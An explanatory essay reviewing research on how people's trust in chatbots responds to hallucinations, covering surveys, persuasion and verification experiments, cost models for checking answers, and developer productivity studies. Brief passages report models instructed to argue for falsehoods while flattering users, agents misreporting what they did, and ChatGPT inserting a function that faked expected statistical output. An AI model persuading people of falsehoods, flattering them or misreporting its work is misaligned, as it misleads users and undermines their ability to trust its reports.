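Surveys can include people who have used chatbots for months. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used an LLM chatbot, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen significantly.

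Trust can stay the same for reasons other than a user seeing a chatbot fail and still believing it. Only 68% of these users said they had personally come across a hallucination, so some of the others may have had nothing to react to. Some had never trusted chatbots much. One wrote, "I was very skeptical from the beginning".

The reports of lost trust are also hard to interpret, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, which seems to have lowered some participants' trust. One wrote that seeing it had cast doubt on all the answers they had ever had from AI. The 31% therefore includes people responding to the researchers' example as well as people responding to their own experience.

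About 38% of the users said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Many decided whether to check based on how serious a mistake would be. One user trusted the information fully when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Another had become a bit suspicious but said, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less". Continuing to use a chatbot in this way can be sensible, and it differs from the unchecked acceptance in the experiments.

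It is harder to know how much people really check. Ryser and colleagues found that some people who said they always verified answers also admitted to relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. The researchers also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Similarly, the students in Jones and colleagues' study rated an advisor as unreliable and then took its advice. What people say about their trust may therefore exaggerate how much a failure changes their behavior.

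### How far the results apply to everyday use

The persuasion rates in Jones and colleagues' experiments were probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because the language models had instructions to persuade. A chatbot that makes a mistake by accident has no instruction to defend it, and may back down when a user objects. Even with orders never to change sides, the models gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood. The models also flattered people, and people who were flattered in a model's first message were more likely to change their minds. The experiments did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the change.

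However, the orders to persuade don't explain why people deferred to chatbots in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues used errors that a model made without being told to persuade anyone, and people readily accepted them. Jones and colleagues may have made persuasion harder than usual in one respect, because their advisor had to talk people out of an answer they had already given, whereas people often ask chatbots about things on which they have no view.

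The sessions were also too short, at five conversations, seven puzzles or six film questions, to show what happens over months of use. On the Beta model of trust, a long and mostly good history would soften the effect of several errors in a row, so a regular user might react less than these participants did. But a regular user also has more time to discover which tasks a chatbot does badly, and none of these experiments can show which effect is stronger. They also provide little evidence about how people respond to ordinary error rates, because most people will use chatbots far more accurate than an advisor that is wrong every time. The advisor that was right half the time is a little closer to ordinary experience, and it persuaded 80% of the unsure students even with feedback.

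Three of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology undergraduates at a single American university. The fourth used a wider group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from the students. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject answered more questions about it correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, and Shaw and Nave found that such people were also less affected by whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

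Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so their participants had little reason to resist the chatbot's wrong ones. The small payments in the other studies suggest that higher stakes would help somewhat, but the Alabama lawyer filed the false citations even with a professional reputation at stake. Caring about accuracy helps only if a person also stops to question the answer and has a way to check it.

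Perhaps the biggest difference from everyday life is that participants had no other source to consult. Jones and colleagues told them not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. The students could accept the advisor's answer or use their own, which for the hardest questions was little better than a guess. Outside the laboratory, a user can open a search engine, ask a colleague or try another chatbot. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey had gone back to "normal 'googling'" for information.

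The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people judge an answer they can't check than of whether they would check it if they could. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the people who overrode the model had looked elsewhere for an answer. Participants in these studies also got immediate feedback from a source they had no reason to doubt, and few chatbot users get anything like it.

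## Why do many chatbot errors leave trust unchanged?

In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants relied less on a bad chatbot when they learned the right answers, but hardly adjusted their reliance when they didn't. Learning the right answer isn't enough, though, because an error lowers reliance only if the user notices it, blames the chatbot for it, takes it as a sign of how the chatbot will do on the next task, and remembers it when that task comes.

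Because all four things have to happen, small chances of failure add up. Suppose a user who has got as far as any one step has a 60% chance of getting through it. The chance of getting through all four is then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

and about seven errors in eight would leave reliance where it was. The 60% is only an illustration. Researchers have studied noticing much more than the other steps, and nobody seems to have followed the same users through all four.

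### Errors that people do not notice

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can't easily spot a wrong answer, and later events may not reveal the error either. Someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years, and someone who sends a chatbot's poor cover letter learns only that another candidate got the job.

People also miss errors that are in front of them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants judged whether the reasoning contained an error and rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

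| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who saw flawed reasoning and caught the error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed the error rated it at 3.12, about the same as people who saw reasoning with no error.

The researchers couldn't assign people to catch or miss an error, so noticing errors may not explain the whole gap in trust. Some people may have already distrusted the system and looked harder for faults. Trust also closely followed whether people agreed with the model's verdict, and people who disagree with a conclusion have a reason to look for faults in the argument. Still, the kinds of error that people caught more often also lowered average trust more, which is what we would expect if noticing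 an error reduces trust.

Everyday users probably catch fewer errors than the participants did, because nobody asks them after each answer whether it contained one. Participants had the most trouble spotting missing steps, which were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined six models' reasoning without planting any errors in it. Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error, from 50% when the reasoning was full of words like "might" and "perhaps" to 41% when it was full of words like "definitely". Trust barely changed, so the confident tone seems to have made people less watchful without making them more trusting.

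People who look for a chatbot's faults don't necessarily find them. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. In 551 conversations, the participants mostly tested topics from their everyday use and often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they considered the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems.

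It is reasonable to trust a chatbot more after looking for faults and finding none, provided that the search would probably have found any that existed. Users' own searches may miss them. Tolsdorf says in the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* that ordinary users seem to lack good strategies for testing a model's limits, and that this is probably a particular problem with subtle harms such as implicit bias.

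The rise in trust among people who did find problems is harder to justify. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people judge a chatbot largely by how well it performs and how useful it seems, so perhaps one bad response counted for little in an otherwise helpful conversation. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were also less likely to report problems, which would help keep their trust high.

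How people work with an answer probably matters too. When Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's responses, the people who overrelied most tended to skip the task instructions at the start and copy whole sections of the chatbot's text. Those who overrelied least read the instructions carefully and often edited what they had pasted, which required them to read it.

Serious errors may be no easier to spot than minor ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. One way an agent can fail is by misreporting what it has done. The failures that users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

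These are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, though, not measurements of whether people notice them. People who reported experiencing a type of failure thought it was easier to notice than other people did. They may have learned what to look for. Another possible explanation is that people who miss a failure don't know they have experienced it, so only those who noticed it report it.

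### Who checks, and what checking finds

A user who doesn't know the answer can still look it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how much this helps by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

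Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some but not others. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked, but those with more general trust in chatbots were significantly less likely to consult other sources. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

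People visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were hard for it. Their doubts helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. In written comments, many participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, which does little to catch plausible errors.

Those who checked often failed to find the error. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better answers, probably because of the questions Yazan and colleagues chose. One asked which non-primate animals were first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many sources call it the first. A quick search could therefore seem to support the chatbot's wrong answer. It is much easier to check whether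 a court case exists, because a real one would appear in the law reports.

People who made more use of other AI tools gave more correct answers overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion, rather than from the second opinion itself.

The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but the evidence is weak. The estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though not quite statistically significant, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth also did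 not significantly reduce the number of questions people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

### How an answer removes doubt

Not knowing something can be a protection, since a person who realizes that they don't know has a reason to look further. The five film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's answer can remove this protection even when it is false. When nothing was at stake, people without the model answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% of those who had it. In one experiment, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with it only 3%. Confidence more than doubled in the one experiment that measured it. (Press reports such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* run these results together, though they come from different experiments.)

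For every 100 questions, people lost at least 18 right answers that they would have given by themselves, so ignorance alone can't explain this result. If they had only used the model to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have got about as many questions right as before and replaced their "I don't know"s with wrong answers. In the cases where they lost a right answer, they knew it or could have guessed it, and the model contradicted them. They gave up their own answer even though the disagreement could have exposed the model's error.

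Paying people for accuracy made them a little more willing to admit they didn't know, at least when the researchers repeated the payment rule with every question. People with the model declined to answer 8% of the time when paid for accuracy and 2% when not. For people without the model, the rates were 41% and 32%. Payment raised the rate by similar amounts in both groups, and a large gap between them remained.

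Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments didn't know that the model they were using was almost always wrong. The researchers argue that its error rate means deferring to it cannot have been sensible delegation, but someone used to chatbots such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had some reason to expect a good answer. When the researchers tried those three on the same six questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people can't recognize a false answer by reading it than that people are careless.

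### Whose fault was it?

Users who notice an error may not know what caused it, because a chatbot's answer depends partly on what they typed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, point out that users of generative AI are often unsure whether they or the tool are more at fault. A user who asks a coding assistant to "fix" a program and gets back something unwanted may reasonably wonder whether the request was too vague.

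Users who blame their own wording for an error may learn to write better prompts without becoming any warier of the chatbot. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants how hard a task looked, one of the available answers was that the AI tool could do the task but the participant could not figure out the prompt. Someone who thinks this after a failure still believes in the tool. Blaming one's inexperience could have the same effect. The Alabama lawyer attributed the errors in the opening brief to a first use of an AI research tool, which implies that a second use would go better.

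It is plausible that many errors leave trust unchanged because users blame their own prompts, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often they do, or of whether blaming the prompt leads them to rely on the chatbot more. Older evidence gives some reason for doubt. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a forecasting model more quickly than in themselves. But their participants and the model made separate predictions, so it was clear who had made which error. A fairer test would show the same faulty answer to people who had written the prompt and people who had not, and compare their trust in the chatbot.

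### From one task to the next

A user who blames the chatbot still has to decide what the error says about other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. If *b*(*x*) is the first estimate for question *x*, and *b*(*x* | *x*′) is the estimate after seeing the model's answer to question *x*′, the change in belief is

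Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change what people expected of it on the other (Δ = 0).

Vafa and colleagues collected almost 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task, and trained a program to predict when people would change their estimates. For random pairs of questions, the program estimated an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The researchers had chosen extra pairs that were likely to change people's minds, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. The results suggest that errors change people's estimates for other tasks more often than successes do, but that many errors still don't.

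It is often sensible not to judge a chatbot's ability at one task by its performance on another. Its knowledge of television sitcoms, for example, is little evidence of its skill at arithmetic. Even when two tasks are similar, judging one by the other can mislead people, because chatbots' abilities are uneven. In one example, the model Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then got a nearly identical problem wrong. People who had seen it solve the first problem became more confident that it would solve the second.

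Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI's abilities as they would a person's. We expect someone who fails an easy question to fail hard ones too, but we forgive someone for failing a hard one. According to the registered plan for their experiment, *Human learning about AI performance*, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard question before and after seeing it pass or fail another question, either easy or hard. Dreyfuss and Raux report strong evidence that people expect AI to struggle with the same questions that humans do. If so, an error on something people find difficult may reduce trust only a little, even if it reveals a real weakness.

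They also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, those that looked less like the answer a person would expect led to significantly lower trust and engagement. This makes it harder for people to match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy, because its false answers often look very much like true ones. An invented court case with a proper citation is as useless to a lawyer as an answer on an unrelated subject, but the unrelated answer would reduce the lawyer's trust far more.

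Anthis and colleagues did not find the same pattern. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from someone else's prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had seen ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they may have had less need to guess the tool's reliability from the difficulty of any one task.

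The number of errors affected the bids only slightly. A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times that success rate.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The matching bid falls by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, while the actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked gambling, which would explain why they bid so little after seeing a tool that worked nine times out of ten. Those reasons don't easily explain why four more failures made so little difference. Participants had just seen the errors, so they had no trouble noticing or remembering them, but they seem to have given them too little weight when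 deciding about the next task.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. This could mean that one bad failure lowers expectations everywhere, which would seem to contradict Vafa and colleagues. It could equally mean that people form a single general impression of a chatbot, which is good if most of its answers seem good, and never learn where it is weak. The paper also found that people were particularly poor at learning an AI's separate strengths and weaknesses.

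Nobody seems to have properly tested whether experts see a chatbot's mistakes in their own field and then believe it about everything else, as many people suspect. A proper test would follow the same people from a subject they know, where they catch errors, to one they don't. The closest evidence concerns only whether people catch errors in subjects they know, and it counts against the idea. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers about it. Jones and colleagues' students were no harder to persuade on subjects they thought they knew.

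Neither group consisted of experts. Average familiarity in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the "more familiar" people may have known just enough to find a common misconception convincing. A tax lawyer reading an answer about tax law knows much more than that. The second half of the claim is at least consistent with Vafa and colleagues' results, because a person who rarely applies lessons from one question to another could catch a chatbot's legal errors and still accept its medical advice.

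### Remembering the error in time

Learning from a chatbot's error helps only if the user remembers the lesson when reading the next answer. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users of AI agents often couldn't recall the range of failures they had encountered when simply asked about them, but that descriptions of specific failures helped them remember. In everyday use, nothing on the screen reminds users of past failures, and a new conversation with a chatbot usually looks the same whether the last one went well or badly.

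People who forget a chatbot's error when surveyed may still remember it at work, where the task itself might remind them. A programmer whose assistant once deleted the wrong file may think of it as soon as another deletion comes up. The short experiments on repeated chatbot errors can't show how much people forget at work, because participants have little time to forget. It is unknown how much of the caution that the students in Jones and colleagues' study learned from feedback would last through a week of ordinary use.

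## When is it reasonable to keep using a chatbot that has failed?

A person can notice a chatbot's error, blame the chatbot for it, remember it, and still be right to use the chatbot again. People keep reading the weather forecast after it has been wrong because they would do worse without it. Whether it is reasonable to keep using a chatbot depends on how much work it saves, how often it fails, how hard its answers are to check, and how much harm an uncaught error would do.

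### Three ways to get a task done

Suppose someone has to write a short report. They could write it alone, at a cost of *d*. They could have the chatbot write it and then check it, which costs *c* for the check and a further *r* for redoing the work if it turns out to be bad. Or they could use the chatbot's version unchecked and lose *L* if it contains an error. If the chatbot gets a share *p* of such reports wrong, the average costs are:

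working alone = *d*

using the chatbot and checking = *c* + *p* × *r*

accepting unchecked = *p* × *L*

This assumes that checking catches every error, that people make no errors when they work alone, and that asking the chatbot takes no time.

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write alone and 10 to check, and the chatbot gets 5% of reports wrong, each of which takes 30 minutes to fix. Using the chatbot and checking its report then takes 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11.5 minutes on average, less than a fifth of the time needed to work alone. Accepting the report unchecked saves more time only if 0.05 × *L* is less than 11.5, where *L* is the number of minutes lost to an uncaught error, so *L* must be less than 230.

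After the chatbot fails, the user doubles their estimate of its error rate to 10%. Using it and checking its answer now takes 13 minutes, still far less than 60. But accepting the answer unchecked takes the least time only if an uncaught error wastes less than 130 minutes.

| Average cost in minutes | Error rate of 5% | Error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60 | 60 |
| Using the chatbot and checking | 11.5 | 13 |
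| Accepting unchecked, if an error costs 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Accepting unchecked, if an error costs 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Accepting unchecked, if an error costs 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

In this example, someone who would lose 150 minutes to an uncaught error should start checking the chatbot's work after the failure. Someone who would lose only 20 minutes can carry on without checking, and someone who would lose 1,000 should have been checking all along. None of them has a reason to give up the chatbot and go back to working alone.

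It is reasonable for a fairly new user to roughly double their estimate of a chatbot's error rate after one failure. If they have seen one error in 20 answers and the next answer is wrong, the error rate they have observed rises from 5% to 9.5%, or two in 21. With a longer track record, one failure would change the estimate less, as in the Beta model.

### When a failure is a reason to stop

The numbers in the example strongly favor the chatbot. Even if it got every report wrong, using it would take 40 minutes per report, compared with 60 without it, because a bad draft still saves half the work. If fixing a bad draft took the full 60 minutes, working alone would be faster on average only if the chatbot failed more than five times in six.

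The result changes when checking takes almost as long as doing the work. If checking took 58 minutes, using the chatbot would take 59.5 minutes at the lower error rate and 61 at the higher one, so the failure would make working alone the faster choice. This can easily happen with research on an unfamiliar subject, where the only way to check an answer may be to redo the research.

Checks that miss errors can also make it sensible to stop. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a quick web search could seem to confirm a wrong answer. Suppose that a check catches only half the errors and that each of the others costs 1,500 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, the average cost of using the chatbot and checking is

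10 + 0.05 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1,500) ≈ 48 minutes

and at 10% it is about 87. The user was right to use the chatbot before the failure and would be right to give it up afterwards, at least for this task. So the case for carrying on is strongest when checks are cheap and reliable, and it weakens quickly when the stakes are high and checks are poor.

### The same sum for a court filing

Citations in a court filing are a good example of work where it makes sense to use a chatbot and check its output. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, a 20-citation brief would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one.

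Suppose that looking up a citation takes three minutes and replacing a bad one takes 30. Checking then takes about five minutes per citation on average, including replacements, and skipping the check makes sense only if an uncaught error would hurt the lawyer less than losing 76 minutes of work. The Alabama lawyer had to pay $17,200, which few lawyers earn in 76 minutes. A lookup shows only that a case exists, and the lawyer also has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. If reading raised the three minutes to 20, the limit would still be only about five and a half hours.

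Fake citations also harm people other than the lawyer. Opposing counsel has to hunt for cases that don't exist, the court has to deal with the error, and the client may lose the appeal. A lawyer who counts only the risk of being punished will set *L* too low and may wrongly conclude that skipping the check is sensible.

Checking takes far less effort when the lawyer asks the same chatbot to shorten a paragraph, because the lawyer only has to read the result. The chatbot may also still be good at shortening text, even though it has just invented a case.

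### What users do after a failure

Many users seem to decide task by task whether to keep using a chatbot that has failed them. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American research university between May and September 2025. Thirty-five had come across hallucinations and 25 described losing trust. Twenty-two had stopped using a chatbot for particular tasks because it was more trouble than it was worth, but only one avoided chatbots entirely. Thirty-one said they checked answers against sources other than a chatbot.

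One student stopped using chatbots to find research papers after the chatbots kept inventing papers, but kept using them for other tasks. Sifting through the fakes, the student said, would "take me as much time or more" than finding the real papers. In this case, *c* + *p* × *r* exceeds *d*.

Viana and colleagues describe continued use as a cycle with three stages. A failure makes the user aware of a risk. The user then reduces it, for example by checking answers, rewording prompts or not using the chatbot for certain work. Some risk always remains, so the user justifies accepting it, until another failure restarts the cycle.

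A doctoral student who used ChatGPT to write statistical code went through all three stages. The student noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, then found that ChatGPT had included a function that generated the expected result. After this and another failure, the student went back to documentation and programming forums, and used the chatbot only when those didn't help. The student justified still using it by limiting it to things that "don't have to be like a hundred percent accurate".

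The student had accepted the function without noticing it and might easily have published the graph. The cycle begins only when a user notices a failure, so it describes how people respond to errors they catch but is little help in understanding the ones they miss. Interviews also can't establish whether people check as often as they say.

### Are users satisfied, or do they feel they have no choice?

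Viana and colleagues argue that students keep using chatbots because of pressure from peers, employers and universities, not because they are satisfied with them. They also argue that the work of checking and justifying hides how poorly the tools serve students. One student said of the job market, "if you're not doing it, somebody else is". Students who had learned English as a foreign language also faced pressure from academic journals and supervisors, who expect fluent English. Nine of the 15 said chatbots helped put them on an equal footing with native speakers.

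The interviews support part of this. Seventeen students justified their use by citing their institutions' demands, and 15 by saying that their peers used chatbots too. The interviewer had asked what their friends and peers used chatbots for, which may have prompted some of these comparisons. But 29 students cited efficiency and 33 said they used the chatbot only for tasks it suited, as one would expect from people who found it useful. One of them said it saved "hours a day" of tedious work.

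Viana and colleagues ask why people would need so many justifications if the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. One answer is that a tool can be worth using even when it has drawbacks that bother people. Some students were ashamed of using it, and 20 of them worried that their skills were fading.

Pressure can also be a sensible reason to keep using a chatbot. If everyone else in a department uses one, a student who refuses spends the extra time and also risks falling behind, so pressure raises *d*. Continuing may then be the best choice for each student even if all of them would be happier had nobody started. Their continued use can therefore be rational without being a sign of approval.

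Pressure is a worse excuse for failing to check. A deadline makes people more reluctant to spend time checking, but it doesn't reduce the harm from an uncaught error. One student who normally didn't use chatbots for brainstorming did so when stressed and out of time.

### Trust that depends on checking

The annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In 2025, respondents seemed to be using AI tools more but trusting them less. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while the share with a favorable view of them fell from 72% to about 60%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) also reported falling trust in the tools' output.

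The latest results no longer fit that account. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, 62% viewed AI favorably. Stack Overflow reports that the share with some trust in its output rose from 31% to 87%, but most of this increase may come from a change in the answer options. In earlier surveys people chose a degree of trust, whereas most of the 2026 options described when or for which tasks they trusted the output.

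| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

A programmer who runs and tests every piece of AI-written code might have reported distrust in 2025 and chosen the top answer in 2026 without having changed. If many did, part of the earlier gap between use and trust is easy to explain. These programmers used the tools heavily, despite distrusting them, because they could catch the mistakes.

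The tasks developers choose to use AI for fit this explanation. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. When developing with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot software that customers already rely on. Errors are easier to spot in familiar code, and they do more damage once the software is live. Like the students' accounts, though, these answers are self-reported.

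### When a new model replaces the old one

Even an accurate record of a chatbot's performance can go out of date, because companies replace their models often. A failure by last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) work at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they report fast progress on the skills needed for AI research, and they add that these skills are getting harder to measure.

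METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much a change of model can matter. In a pilot experiment, participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Someone who had given up on Opus 4.6 for such work would have been wrong to assume that Fable 5 was no better.

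But a new model isn't necessarily better at everything, as the uneven record of ChatGPT's models on legal citations shows. Past successes are also weaker evidence once the model changes, so a user who had safely stopped checking one kind of answer has some reason to start again. It is sensible to try the new model on a few tasks with answers that are easy to check before assuming that it has fixed its predecessor's errors or that it still makes them.

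### Users can get the sum wrong

The argument so far has assumed that people know roughly how much time they lose by checking or not checking, but often they don't. Because many errors go unnoticed, users are likely to underestimate *p*. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of reports wrong, its user has noticed only half of these errors, and an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes. The user thinks they lose an average of 10 minutes per report by skipping the check and 11.5 by checking, so skipping looks better. The true averages are 20 minutes for skipping and 13 for checking.

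The user in this example is wrong to stop checking but still right to use the chatbot, because 20 minutes is much less than 60. Using it at all is usually a mistake only if the person misjudges how much work it saves.

Programmers made that mistake in METR's best-known experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time, but they could ignore it if they thought it wouldn't help.

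The developers expected AI to save them 24% of the time their tasks took, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers had plenty of opportunity to notice the AI's failures. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most said they had to make major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. They caught and fixed many errors but kept believing that the tool was saving them time.

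Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept a slower method because it is less tiring. Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that the lower effort explained the slowdown, and it wouldn't explain why the developers thought they had been faster.

The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they used tools from early 2025. The researchers warned that better tools might speed up the same people on the same work. The gap of about 40 percentage points between AI's actual effect on the developers' speed and the effect they believed it had is still relevant. It suggests that users who keep a chatbot because they sincerely believe it saves them time may be wrong.

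METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though chance could explain both differences. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the results unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

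METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part in the experiment held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so the true time savings may well have been larger than the estimates. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

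Other methods give larger estimates. According to METR's (2026) analysis of 5,305 session records, tasks that seven of its staff members did with a coding agent would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. However, a language model estimated the time without AI, and the records covered only tasks that people had chosen to give the agent.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in the value of their work on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

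The survey also separated value from speed, and the typical claim for value was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times as much. People may use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken much longer by hand but matters little to the project. The time such a task would have taken by hand is the wrong figure for *d*, because the realistic alternative was not to do it at all.

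## Do unpredictable success and past effort keep people prompting?

A programmer who has asked a chatbot to fix the same bug six times, and seen every fix fail, may still ask a seventh time. Each prompt takes so little time that sending it hardly feels like a decision, but the prompts can fill an evening. Two older ideas from psychology might explain this. Unpredictable success may make a habit hard to break, or people may hate to abandon something they have already put work into. Both ideas concern why people keep using a chatbot. They don't explain why people accept its answers without checking them, since the programmer in this example tests every fix.

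### Rewards that come only some of the time

In psychology, a reward reinforces an action if it makes the action more frequent, and a schedule is the rule that decides when the reward comes. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, worked through 15 kinds of schedule, mostly with hungry pigeons that pecked a key for food. These are the basic ones:

| Schedule | When a peck brings food |
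|---|---|
| Continuous reinforcement | Every time |
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of pecks, such as every hundredth |
| Variable ratio | After a number of pecks that varies around an average |
| Fixed interval | On the first peck after a set time has passed |
| Variable interval | On the first peck after a time that varies around an average |
| Extinction | Never |

Every schedule between the first row and the last is a form of intermittent reinforcement. Skinner had come across it more than 25 years earlier, when he was running out of food pellets one Saturday afternoon and wondered why he had to reward a rat every time it pressed a bar. He began rewarding only some presses, and to his amazement the rats pressed more.

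A slot machine uses a kind of variable ratio schedule in which every play has the same chance of winning, regardless of earlier losses. A chatbot that sometimes fails is a little like this, since any prompt might work. But the chance of success depends on the task and the wording of the prompt, and a failed attempt can show the user what to change.

After rewards stop, animals and people usually keep repeating an action longer if it was rewarded only some of the time than if it was rewarded every time. Researchers call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

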